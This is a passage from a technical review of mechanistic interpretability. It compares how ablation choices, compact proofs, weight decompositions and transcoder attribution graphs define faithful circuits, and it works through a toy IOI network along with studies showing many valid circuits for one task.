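Reading a head's contribution off a normal run involves no intervention, but it still compares the head's output with zero, which is a choice of baseline. McGrath and colleagues show that the contribution they measured equals, apart from its sign, the direct effect of setting the layer's output to zero while everything else stays fixed. If a head raised the logit of "Mary" by 2 on every prompt, this measurement would credit it with the full 2 points, whereas resampling its output from the same prompts would give it no credit.

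The realist might instead include everything that the intact model uses in producing its answer. The circuit would then include the positions in X-Proportion and the IOI mechanism that makes the model predict a name. But the usual evidence that a model uses a signal is that the output would change if the signal were different. If a signal is the same on every prompt in the task, the prompts provide no other value to try, so the researcher has to choose one.

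## Definitions that start from the weights

Unlike its activations, a network's weights don't change from prompt to prompt, and they determine its output on every possible input. Someone who understood the weights well enough might be able to explain how the network does a task without having to replace any activations. Researchers have tried to do this by proving theorems about a network, splitting its weights into parts, or rewriting its computation in units that are easier to read.

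### Proofs of a model's accuracy

For Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, an explanation is good if it helps someone write a short proof that the model performs well. Their theorems have the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

M is the intact model, t is an input and l is the right answer. The score f is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of inputs. The theorem therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least b.

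A proof consists of a program C, which takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a general argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy of any model of the same design. Running C on a particular model then proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The general argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations that C performs. At one extreme, C runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. At the other, C does nothing and returns 0.

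The test case was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It takes four integers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points and tried 102 proof strategies on each.

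| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the model's behaviour once one accepts the structure that the proof relies on.

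The brute-force proof checks all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the model answers 50 on the input (50, 12, 31, 20), it is enough to check inputs made from 50, the final number 20, and one of the other two numbers, such as (50, 12, 12, 20) and (50, 31, 31, 20). The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary, however long the lists are. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

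The sub-cubic proofs avoid even these cases by using more of the explanation. For instance, they group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group. Some also replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one in which a number's score depends only on its size.

Gross and colleagues measured how accurate this simplification is for each of the 151 models by taking the ratio of the attention table's largest singular value to its second largest. The ratio is higher when a single pattern captures more of the table. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models in which the simplification was more accurate. The trend was clearest for one strategy, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. "Faithful" here means that the simplified weights are close to the real ones, and checking this requires no ablation.

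### The worst case inside a proof

A simplification always leaves a remainder, and the proof has to account for every effect the remainder could have. Suppose one part of a model adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But if the worst case is computed separately for each part, with y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, the proof can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. The trick missing from the last row of the table reduces this kind of loss by combining everything that depends on y into a single term before computing the worst case.

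Such tricks work only by exploiting some known structure. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried simplifying three of these separately. Each remainder was small, but the error bound had to allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. This made it orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, an explanation could be correct about everything that matters and still not yield a useful short proof.

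Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation" because the proofs assign the most harmful values to whatever the explanation leaves out. Hadad and colleagues' patching-robust circuits must also withstand a worst case. But in a proof, the choice of worst case cannot make the result false. Every valid proof puts a lower bound on the intact model's accuracy, so two proofs that allow for different worst cases cannot contradict each other, and allowing for a worse case than necessary only weakens the bound.

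To this extent, compact proofs remove the dependence on ablation. But when researchers use the proofs to grade explanations, the grades depend on the researchers as well as the explanations. The two sub-cubic proofs in the table have about the same length and the same number of unexplained dimensions, yet one bound is twice the other, so the grade partly reflects the skill of whoever writes the proof. Gross and colleagues also report that, across all their strategies, more understanding tended to go with looser bounds, because a more compressed explanation loses more detail. Researchers therefore have to judge an explanation on both length and tightness, and decide how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof.

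A compact proof does not single out a circuit, either. The theorem specifies a task by its inputs, correct answers and score, but it concerns the whole network. One could define the circuit as the parts that the proof computes exactly, and the complement as the parts that it bounds. A longer proof would then usually give a larger circuit, and under the brute-force proof the circuit would be the entire model.

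### From hand-written proofs to automatic ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, judged interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and found compact proofs promising. They cite two research groups that published incompatible explanations of the same kind of model on the same task. Proofs offer a way to choose between such explanations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), later work on small networks for this type of task found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

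Writing a new proof by hand for every model is slow, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out a general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. If εₗ is the bound on the reconstruction error at layer l, then

εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error, and τₗ is the new error added as the features pass through the layer. The bound can grow quickly as errors accumulate across layers. If every layer could double an error and added 0.1 of its own, the bound after ten layers would be 102.3.

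With current crosscoders, the bounds are useful for a single MLP layer but not for a full model. The paper therefore uses part of τ to measure how much features interact instead. When interactions were penalised during training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one MLP layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. The experiment measured this by setting the other features to zero, so although the project began with proofs, it used zero ablation to test its results.

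### Components that add up to the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, also begin with a test that involves no ablation. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and look for components P₁, P₂ and so on such that

P₁ + P₂ + … = θ

Researchers who decompose a network's weights θ into components call the components faithful if they add up to θ. They distinguish this from the behavioural faithfulness of a circuit. Two networks can behave identically with different weights, so adding up to θ is a stricter standard than reproducing the network's behaviour.

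However, a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 9 − 4. Braun and colleagues therefore also require that the network need as few components as possible on any one input, and that each component be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few independent directions.

The first of these requirements reintroduces ablation. Braun and colleagues imagine a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Setting this component to zero should not change the output on inputs that do not involve the fact. Checking this exactly would mean running the network with every possible combination of components removed, so they estimate each component's importance from gradients. They then run the network with all but the most important components set to zero, and train the remaining components to reproduce the original output.

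Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, make the connection explicit by defining a component's importance as the extent to which it cannot be ablated. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents and give each one an importance g between 0 and 1 for the input at hand. They then multiply the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, and one with g = 0 can end up at any strength. The output should stay about the same for every choice of the random numbers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends this method to small transformers.

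The result of setting weight components to zero still depends on how the network is parameterized, although zero may seem less arbitrary for weights than for activations because the components add up to the network and some can be left out of the sum. Both of these methods leave the biases intact and always active, so an ablation can remove a constant signal if the weights supply it but not if a bias does.

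### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* why it isn't enough for components to sum to the network's weights. Suppose someone invents a component for each training example that gives the network's output on that example, then adds one last component equal to the difference between the real weights and the sum of the others. The components now sum exactly to the weights, and each input needs only one of them, but they form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works.

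To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to be preserved whichever combination of the unimportant components is present, including none of them. The lookup table fails because switching on the components for other examples would spoil the output. Two components that cancel each other out both count as important, because removing both preserves the output but removing only one does not. During training, an adversary enforces the requirement by searching for the combination that damages the output most.

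Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method produced about 10,000 subcomponents in active use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. They then looked for the subcomponents that lead the model to give "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched once with only the unimportant subcomponents switched off, and once with random and adversarial combinations. The table gives the probability of "her" under each test.

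| Search | Subcomponents | All others off | Random combinations | Adversarial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. They even work when "lady" replaces "princess". Bushnaq and colleagues still consider this small graph unfaithful, because it leaves out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. They believe the same problem affects much of the circuit-finding literature.

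This matches Miller and colleagues' result, with weights in place of activations. The prompt, answer and network are the same in both rows, but the circuit is 25 times larger under the stricter ablation. The measure of success also matters. Both searches selected for a high probability of "her", and with everything else off, both sets of subcomponents gave it a much higher probability than the intact model's 0.586. A search for subcomponents that matched the model's probability might have returned a different set.

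There is also no natural point at which to stop making the test stricter. In the decomposition of the whole model, the KL divergence from the original was 0.83 when the adversary took 20 steps to find a damaging combination, and 40.2 when it took 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference from parts of the network that are hardly in use. They suggest basing the required robustness on which ablations people will want to perform in practice, and on which inputs, but acknowledge that this answer is not fully satisfying.

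Parameter decomposition therefore moves the dependence on ablation to the step of finding a circuit for a particular task. The requirement that the components add up to the network's weights involves no ablation, but it applies to the whole network and doesn't specify which components a task uses. To find a circuit for "her", a researcher has to choose an ablation and a measure of success.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes an alternative that looks for directions in the weights that account for the network's gradients on individual examples. Gradients measure how the output would respond to tiny changes in the weights, so this method doesn't have to remove any component. But gradients can miss large effects. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change makes almost no difference, but removing the signal behind that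 attention might change the output completely.

### Graphs of a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a language model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that were easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

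To study a single prompt, they make the replacement exact. They fix the attention patterns at the values they have in the original model and add a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong. The corrected model then has the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. An attribution graph shows how its features influence one another. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

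A = a · w

where a is the activity of s and w the weight connecting it to t. The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input, before a threshold decides whether it becomes active.

Drawing this graph requires no ablation, because all the activities come from a normal run of the model. But the strength of the edge from s to t is how much t's input would fall if s were zero and everything else stayed the same. The graph therefore has the same zero baseline as the direct contributions McGrath and colleagues measured.

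Ameisen and colleagues study the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Their graph includes features that indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym, and these raise the score of "DAG". The graph would count the full effect of such a feature even if its activity were the same on every acronym prompt. Mean ablation over those prompts would then leave its activity unchanged, so a circuit tested that way could leave the feature out.

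A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes and losing a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. One could also score a graph by the share of influence on the output that passes through features rather than through the corrections, which have no explanation. Neither score shows that the original model works in the same way. The exact match with its output does not show this either, because the corrections guarantee that match.

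### Matching how the output comes about

Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the replacement model and the original respond to perturbations. They test it by pushing the original model's activations in the direction of a feature and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs. The experimenter has to choose how far to push, and a large push can take the model outside its normal range, as ablation does.

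Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows why matching outputs is not enough for faithfulness. His example model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, treating each number separately. He trained a transcoder to imitate it on data in which the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) kept recurring, and rewarded the transcoder for using few features at a time. The transcoder memorised this input, which the original model had not done. It developed a single feature that recognises the input and produces the whole answer, whereas a faithful imitation would use three.

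On the recurring input, both networks output 1 in the first three places. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network raises only its first output, but the memorising feature raises all three. The networks' Jacobians, which record how strongly each output responds to a tiny change in each input, therefore differ. When Olah penalised differences between the Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

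This test needs no replacement value. It also avoids one objection to zero ablation, because reordering the neurons or moving a constant does not change the Jacobian. But like mean and resample ablation, it gives no credit to constants, since adding 5 to an output does not change how the output responds to its inputs. The attribution graph, like zero ablation, does give them credit. Olah doubts that the match should be perfect in real models, where neurons that serve several features at once blur the Jacobian.

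A transcoder can also misrepresent the order of steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a small logical model whose workings are known, that the kind of transcoder Ameisen and colleagues use can turn several successive steps into a sum of single steps. The result matches the model's behaviour but doesn't show the intermediate steps.

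Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how far a replacement can depart from the original. Their definition requires that

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖ ≤ δ for every h in a set H

where T is the transcoder and H contains the activations that might arise if someone rephrased a sentence. A verifier proves an upper limit on δ. For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers, where they consider it too large for meaningful interpretation. No ablation is involved, but H is a choice, much like the domain over which a patching-robust circuit has to hold up.

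They also replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, for one type of replacement network, the overlap was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means the features are the same. But GPT-2 itself changed its prediction after 21% of these substitutions, so some of the features may have changed because the model's own computation did, which weakens this evidence against the replacement.

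Even a perfect replacement model would not determine what the circuit for a task is, because an attribution graph explains only one output on one prompt. To describe IOI, a researcher would have to combine the graphs of many prompts and decide whether to keep what they all share. Ameisen and colleagues also tried reading the connections between features directly from the replacement model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for adding small numbers, but in general many of the connections came from interference between unrelated features, and the graphs for single prompts were often easier to understand.

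## What each definition says about one small network

The definitions are easier to compare when they all apply to the same network, and a small enough network can be worked out by hand. The one below is invented, so it can illustrate the definitions but proves nothing about trained models. It has three components, A, B and N, and its output is

y = A·B + 0.2·N

The network performs a simplified version of the IOI task. A outputs c, which is 1 if the next word should be a name and 0 otherwise. B outputs s, which is +1 for one name and −1 for the other. N outputs n, an irrelevant signal that is also +1 or −1. On task prompts, c is always 1, but in general text it is 1 only 10% of the time. The signals s and n are independent of each other and of c, and each takes its two values equally often.

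A circuit does the task if its output points toward the right name, so its score is the average of s·y over task prompts. The intact model scores

E[s·(s + 0.2·n)] = 1

because s² is always 1 and s·n averages zero. The definitions disagree about whether B is a faithful circuit by itself or needs A as well.

### B alone, and A with B

Suppose the circuit is B alone, and the ablation replaces A's output with ã and N's with ñ. If the replacements are independent of the prompt, the score is

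E[s·(ã·s + 0.2·ñ)] = E[ã]

so B's score is just the average value that the ablation gives to A. When the circuit also contains A, the output on task prompts is s + 0.2·ñ, and the score is 1 under every ablation.

| Test | A becomes | N becomes | Calculation for B alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | E[s · 0] = 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Mean, task prompts | 1 | 0 | E[s · s] = 1 | 100% | 100% |
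| Resample, task prompts | 1 | +1 or −1 | E[s · (s ± 0.2)] = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Optimal, task prompts | 1 | 0 | E[s · s] = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Mean, general text | 0.1 | 0 | E[s · 0.1s] = 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| Resample, general text | 1 or 0 | +1 or −1 | 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| Optimal, general text | 0.1 | 0 | E[s · 0.1s] = 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| Worst case, task prompts | 1 | −n | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | error 0.4 | error 0.4 |
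| Worst case, general text | 0 | −n | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | error 1.4 | error 0.4 |

Under resampling from general text, B scores 100% over the task prompts if the donor requires a name and 0% if it doesn't, so its score of 10% is an average over donors. Under mean ablation, B also scores 10%, but because the right answer has a tenth of its normal strength on every prompt.

The optimal constant for A over general text is the value of a that minimises

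0.1·(1 − a)² + 0.9·a²

which is 0.1, the same as the mean, as Li and Janson's result for squared error and a linear response predicts. With absolute error and N held at 0, the average loss is 0.9·max(a, 0.2) + 0.1·(1 − a) for any a from 0 to 0.8. This is lowest at a = 0.2, so B would score 20%. Li and Janson fit their constants on the prompts of the task under study, so their own practice corresponds to the row for task prompts, where B scores 100%.

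The last two rows give the largest change in the output under the patching-robustness test of Hadad and colleagues. For example, if s and n are both 1, the intact output is 1.2. A donor with c = 0 and n = −1 changes B's output to −0.2, a difference of 1.4.

With a tolerance of 0.4, B alone passes on task prompts but not on general text, while A and B together pass on both. A tolerance of 0.3 would require the circuit to include N, even though N is irrelevant to the choice of name.

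### Whether c may vary

Most of the table can be predicted from whether each test lets c be anything other than 1. With means, resampling or optimal constants, B scores 100% when the replacements come from task prompts and 10% when they come from general text. The definitions differ in which alternatives to the actual prompt they allow. The circuit has to detect that a name is needed only if some of those alternatives call for another kind of word.

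Zero ablation seems to be an exception because it has no reference distribution. But in this network, zero is also what A outputs when the next word should not be a name. Zeroing A therefore has the same effect as resampling it from a prompt with c = 0. The network could just as well have used the opposite signal, A′ = 1 − c, with the output

y = (1 − A′)·B + 0.2·N

This version gives the same output on every input, but zeroing A′ now signals that a name *is* needed, so B's score rises from 0% to 100%. The mean of A′ is 0 over task prompts and 0.9 over general text, and replacing A′ with these means gives B 100% and 10%, as before. The score from zeroing depends on how the network encodes c, and the other scores depend on how often c is 1 in the reference distribution.

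So the 10% reflects the reference text more than the network. If half of general text called for a name, B would score 50% with no change to the network. The worst case, by contrast, rises from 0.4 to 1.4 once the domain includes the necessary prompts with c = 0, however rare they are. A researcher who wants a worst-case guarantee therefore has to decide whether to include such prompts, but doesn't have to estimate how common they are.

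The score E[s·y] ignores anything that averages out, so it could be hiding differences between the kinds of ablation. The average squared difference from the intact model's output is more sensitive. For B alone on task prompts, it is

| Replacement | From task prompts | From general text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or optimal | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Resample | 0.08 | 0.98 |

With zeros it is 1.04. Resampling does somewhat worse than means because it inserts definite values that may be wrong for the prompt, which Li and Janson would call spoofing. Inserting a definite value of n adds 0.04 in both columns, and with general text, inserting a definite value of c adds another 0.09. Letting c vary adds far more, 0.81 with means and 0.90 with resampling.

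The kinds of ablation give different results again when we count correct answers. Suppose the circuit is right whenever y has the same sign as s. With means from general text, the output is 0.1·s, so B is right every time. With resampling from the same text, B is right for the 10% of donors with c = 1 but only half the time for the rest, an accuracy of 55%. Under mean ablation, a weak signal is enough for perfect accuracy because the mean also removes the irrelevant signal that would have obscured it.

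The ABC prompts that Wang and colleagues used for their IOI means all call for a name, like the toy network's task prompts. Miller and colleagues would ablate with zeros to test for the mechanism that makes the output a name. In the toy network, ablating with means or resampled values from general text also shows that B lacks this mechanism, under either encoding of c. The edge that carries positions in X-Proportion raises the same issue, with positions in the role of c.

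The formula gives the toy network's whole mechanism, so no further fact about it would settle whether A belongs in the circuit. One can even prove that the intact model always chooses the right name on task prompts, since

s·y = c + 0.2·s·n ≥ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The proof uses the fact that c is 1. A researcher can treat that fact as part of the description of the prompts, or as something the network has to compute and the circuit therefore has to explain. Either way, the circuit can include A, because A and B together pass every test in the table at a tolerance of 0.4. The reason to leave A out is a preference for small circuits, under which any component the circuit can do without is not part of it.

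### What a causal-scrubbing hypothesis has to say about c

In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis determines the swaps. If the hypothesis is that the output depends only on s, the experimenter may replace A's output on one task prompt with its output on any other. A's output is 1 on every task prompt, so the score stays at 100%. A more detailed hypothesis, that the output depends on both c and s, would require a donor with the same c, but all task prompts have the same c. Both hypotheses therefore permit the same swaps, and no result on these prompts could favour one over the other.

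General text does contain donors with a different c, but Redwood Research's procedure draws the prompts and the donors from the same dataset. The behaviour to be explained therefore changes too. Over general text, the intact model's average s·y is 0.1, the share of prompts on which c is 1. If the hypothesis leaves out c, the experimenter replaces A's output with its value on a random prompt, and the average becomes

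0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.1

The first term covers prompts that call for a name, where the average falls from 1 to 0.1. The second covers the others, where it rises from 0 to 0.1. The two changes cancel, and a false hypothesis recovers the full score. The forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends looking at individual samples to catch such cancellation. Here the average squared difference between the scrubbed and intact outputs also reveals it:

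- leaving out c: 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.26
- including c: 0.08

The remaining 0.08 comes from swapping N. So an accurate hypothesis for general text must include the output's dependence on c as well as s, and the experimenter can confirm this dependence only with a measure that compares outputs prompt by prompt.

An interchange intervention tests the role of c more directly. Putting A's output from a prompt with c = 1 into a prompt with c = 0 should change the network's output from 0.2·n to s + 0.2·n, and it does. This test requires prompts from outside the task, because the task prompts don't include both values of c.

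### Redundancy

The toy network has no backup components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The toy network's product works much like an AND gate, and its sum works like an ADDER. The network has no OR gate, which Chen and colleagues found typically joins several backup paths for the same function.

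Adding a backup makes the kind of ablation matter even when the reference distribution stays the same. Suppose a new component B′ outputs s if B's output is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise, so that

y = A·(B + B′) + 0.2·N

B is never 0 in a normal run, so B′ contributes nothing. Now test the circuit made of A and B′ on task prompts, with B ablated:

| Replacement for B | B′ outputs | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
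| Zero | s | s | 100% |
| Mean (also 0) | s | s | 100% |
| Resampled, +1 or −1 | 0 | ±1 ± 0.2 | 0% |

Mean ablation and resampling both use values from task prompts, and c is 1 throughout, yet one of them gives a perfect score to a circuit that omits the component responsible for the output. Redwood Research use a similar example, a network with three modules trained with dropout, to argue for resampling. The third module takes over when the second is knocked out, so zero and mean ablation make the second look unimportant, while resampling it lowers performance.

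### Nonlinear responses

Replacing A's 1 with 0.1 reduces the toy network's answer to a tenth of its strength. A trained network may respond quite differently to a value it has never encountered. Suppose the network passes on B's output at full strength whenever A is above 0.05, and otherwise blocks it. Since A is always 0 or 1 in a normal run, the intact model behaves as before. But the general-text results for B alone now diverge:

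- Mean ablation sets A to 0.1, which is above the threshold, so B scores 100%.
- Resampling still gives 1 for a tenth of donors and 0 for the rest, so B scores 10%.
- Optimal ablation has to choose between blocking B and letting it through. On general text, blocking adds 0.1 to the squared error and letting B through adds 0.9, so it blocks B, and the score is 0%.

All three use the same text, and c varies equally in all of them. Redwood Research describe a related problem in which a model happens to give larger answers when an unimportant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation would make the module look useful on examples where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on examples where it guesses too low.

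### Edges and changed inputs

A sends its output to only one place in the toy network, so ablating A has the same effect as ablating its outgoing edge. If A also multiplied the irrelevant signal N, the output would be A·B + 0.2·A·N. Zeroing only the edge from A to the second term would then give a score of 100%, while zeroing A everywhere would give 0%.

In larger networks, two circuits can contain the same components but connect them differently. Geng and colleagues faced this problem when converting circuits defined by components into circuits defined by edges. They kept every outgoing connection of each component, because copying only the listed edges could lose contributions that the original test preserved.

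A, B and N also read only the prompt, never each other's outputs, so any component kept in the circuit outputs exactly what it does in the intact model, and there is no context distortion. Transformers do have context distortion, and how an ablation ranks circuits can change from task to task. Geng and colleagues compared published circuits with edited versions of the same size, using behaviour under resampling as the standard. For IOI, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation 3.9%. For Greater-Than, mean ablation misranked 1.7% and zero ablation 55.6%. These rates show only that neither method agrees better with resampling on every task.

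## Whether a fixed ablation leaves one circuit and one task

If researchers agreed on a single ablation, circuit scores would be comparable, but two different circuits could still both score perfectly. Researchers usually speak of "the" circuit for a task, which assumes that a fixed test has one right answer. Benchmarks that reward either overlap with one known circuit or the smallest circuit that works are based on the same assumption.

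### Six nodes, sixteen faithful circuits

Hadad and colleagues give a small counterexample, a network of six nodes that receives two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its output is the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) of the nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

Equal signals cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Leaving a node out of a circuit means setting it to 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs, and 16 of the 64 sets of nodes are faithful. Researchers often narrow such a list by asking for a minimal circuit, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal".

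| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one node whose removal breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

A search that removes one node at a time from the whole network would drop v₆ and then stop, because removing any of the other five nodes changes the output. So it would miss all the smaller circuits.

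The circuit v₁ and the circuit v₂, v₄ share no nodes, and neither contains anything superfluous. We can describe v₁ as computing the answer while the other nodes cancel out, or v₂ and v₄ as computing it while v₁ cancels v₃ and v₅. Both descriptions are true on every normal run, and the only reason to favour v₁ is a preference for fewer nodes.

### Two circuits for IOI

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for the same kind of freedom in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, with its zero ablation, but let it select only edges and not weights. After finding one set of edges R, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing them:

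L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the network and σ(lₑ) is how likely the search currently is to keep edge e.

For IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both gave the right name on every prompt. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On Docstring and a range of grammatical tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

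Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups, because both are active when the model runs normally. Their own results make it doubtful that the two work independently in the intact model. When they ablated the first IOI circuit, the rest of the network chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's edges and about 30,000 others. If the second circuit worked independently, one would expect it to keep producing the right answer. Either it depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit, or the other remaining edges interfere with it.

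The researchers then collected 20 IOI circuits, which together covered 7,382 edges. Only 11 edges belonged to all 20 circuits, but 20 random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no edge in common. A circuit made of only those 11 edges gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and one with only three of them reached 86.7%. Those three edges form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), then to the output.

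Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a "negative name mover", which lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no signal about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. The score of the repeated name would then fall more than that of the other name, because it appears twice, leaving the right answer ahead. If so, the circuit solves IOI by a different method from the intact model, where the same head makes the right answer less likely.

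Removing any one of the three edges from the intact model broke this path but left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, presumably because the edges also work together with other connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. When they excluded all three, they could not find a circuit that was more than 80% accurate on IOI as a whole, but they did find accurate circuits for ABBA prompts and BABA prompts separately. Whether the three edges are indispensable therefore depends on whether the two name orders count as one task.

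### Stricter tests and fewer circuits

This freedom exists partly because the circuits only have to give the right answer. Chen and colleagues also ran a search called Edge Pruning from different random starting points, ablating with activations from corrupted prompts. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name, and by 34.0% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. For Docstring, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%. Requiring faithfulness, in the sense of matching the intact model, therefore rules out more circuits than requiring accuracy does, but it still leaves several.

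The ablation also affects how much the circuits vary. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it processed the heads within a layer. With resampling, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them, compared with 302 of 6,951 with zero ablation.

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500. If the edges' contributions to the output approximately add up, many different selections will give nearly the same total, and the small differences will not change which answer scores highest. This makes it likely that many subgraphs can give the right answers, but it does not imply that the intact model contains many separate mechanisms for the task.

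### Counting every explanation

Researchers can check every subgraph of a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two bits. They ran each subgraph with everything else removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits. These counts exclude interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1.

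Even the stricter tests of causal abstraction left more than one explanation. Working in the other direction, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for those that began with a circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that began with an algorithm. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

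These totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations. Méloux and colleagues did not require the 85 circuits to be minimal, so some may differ only by a connection that has no effect. XOR also has just four inputs, apart from the random noise they added, so a neuron can be interpreted in many ways. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

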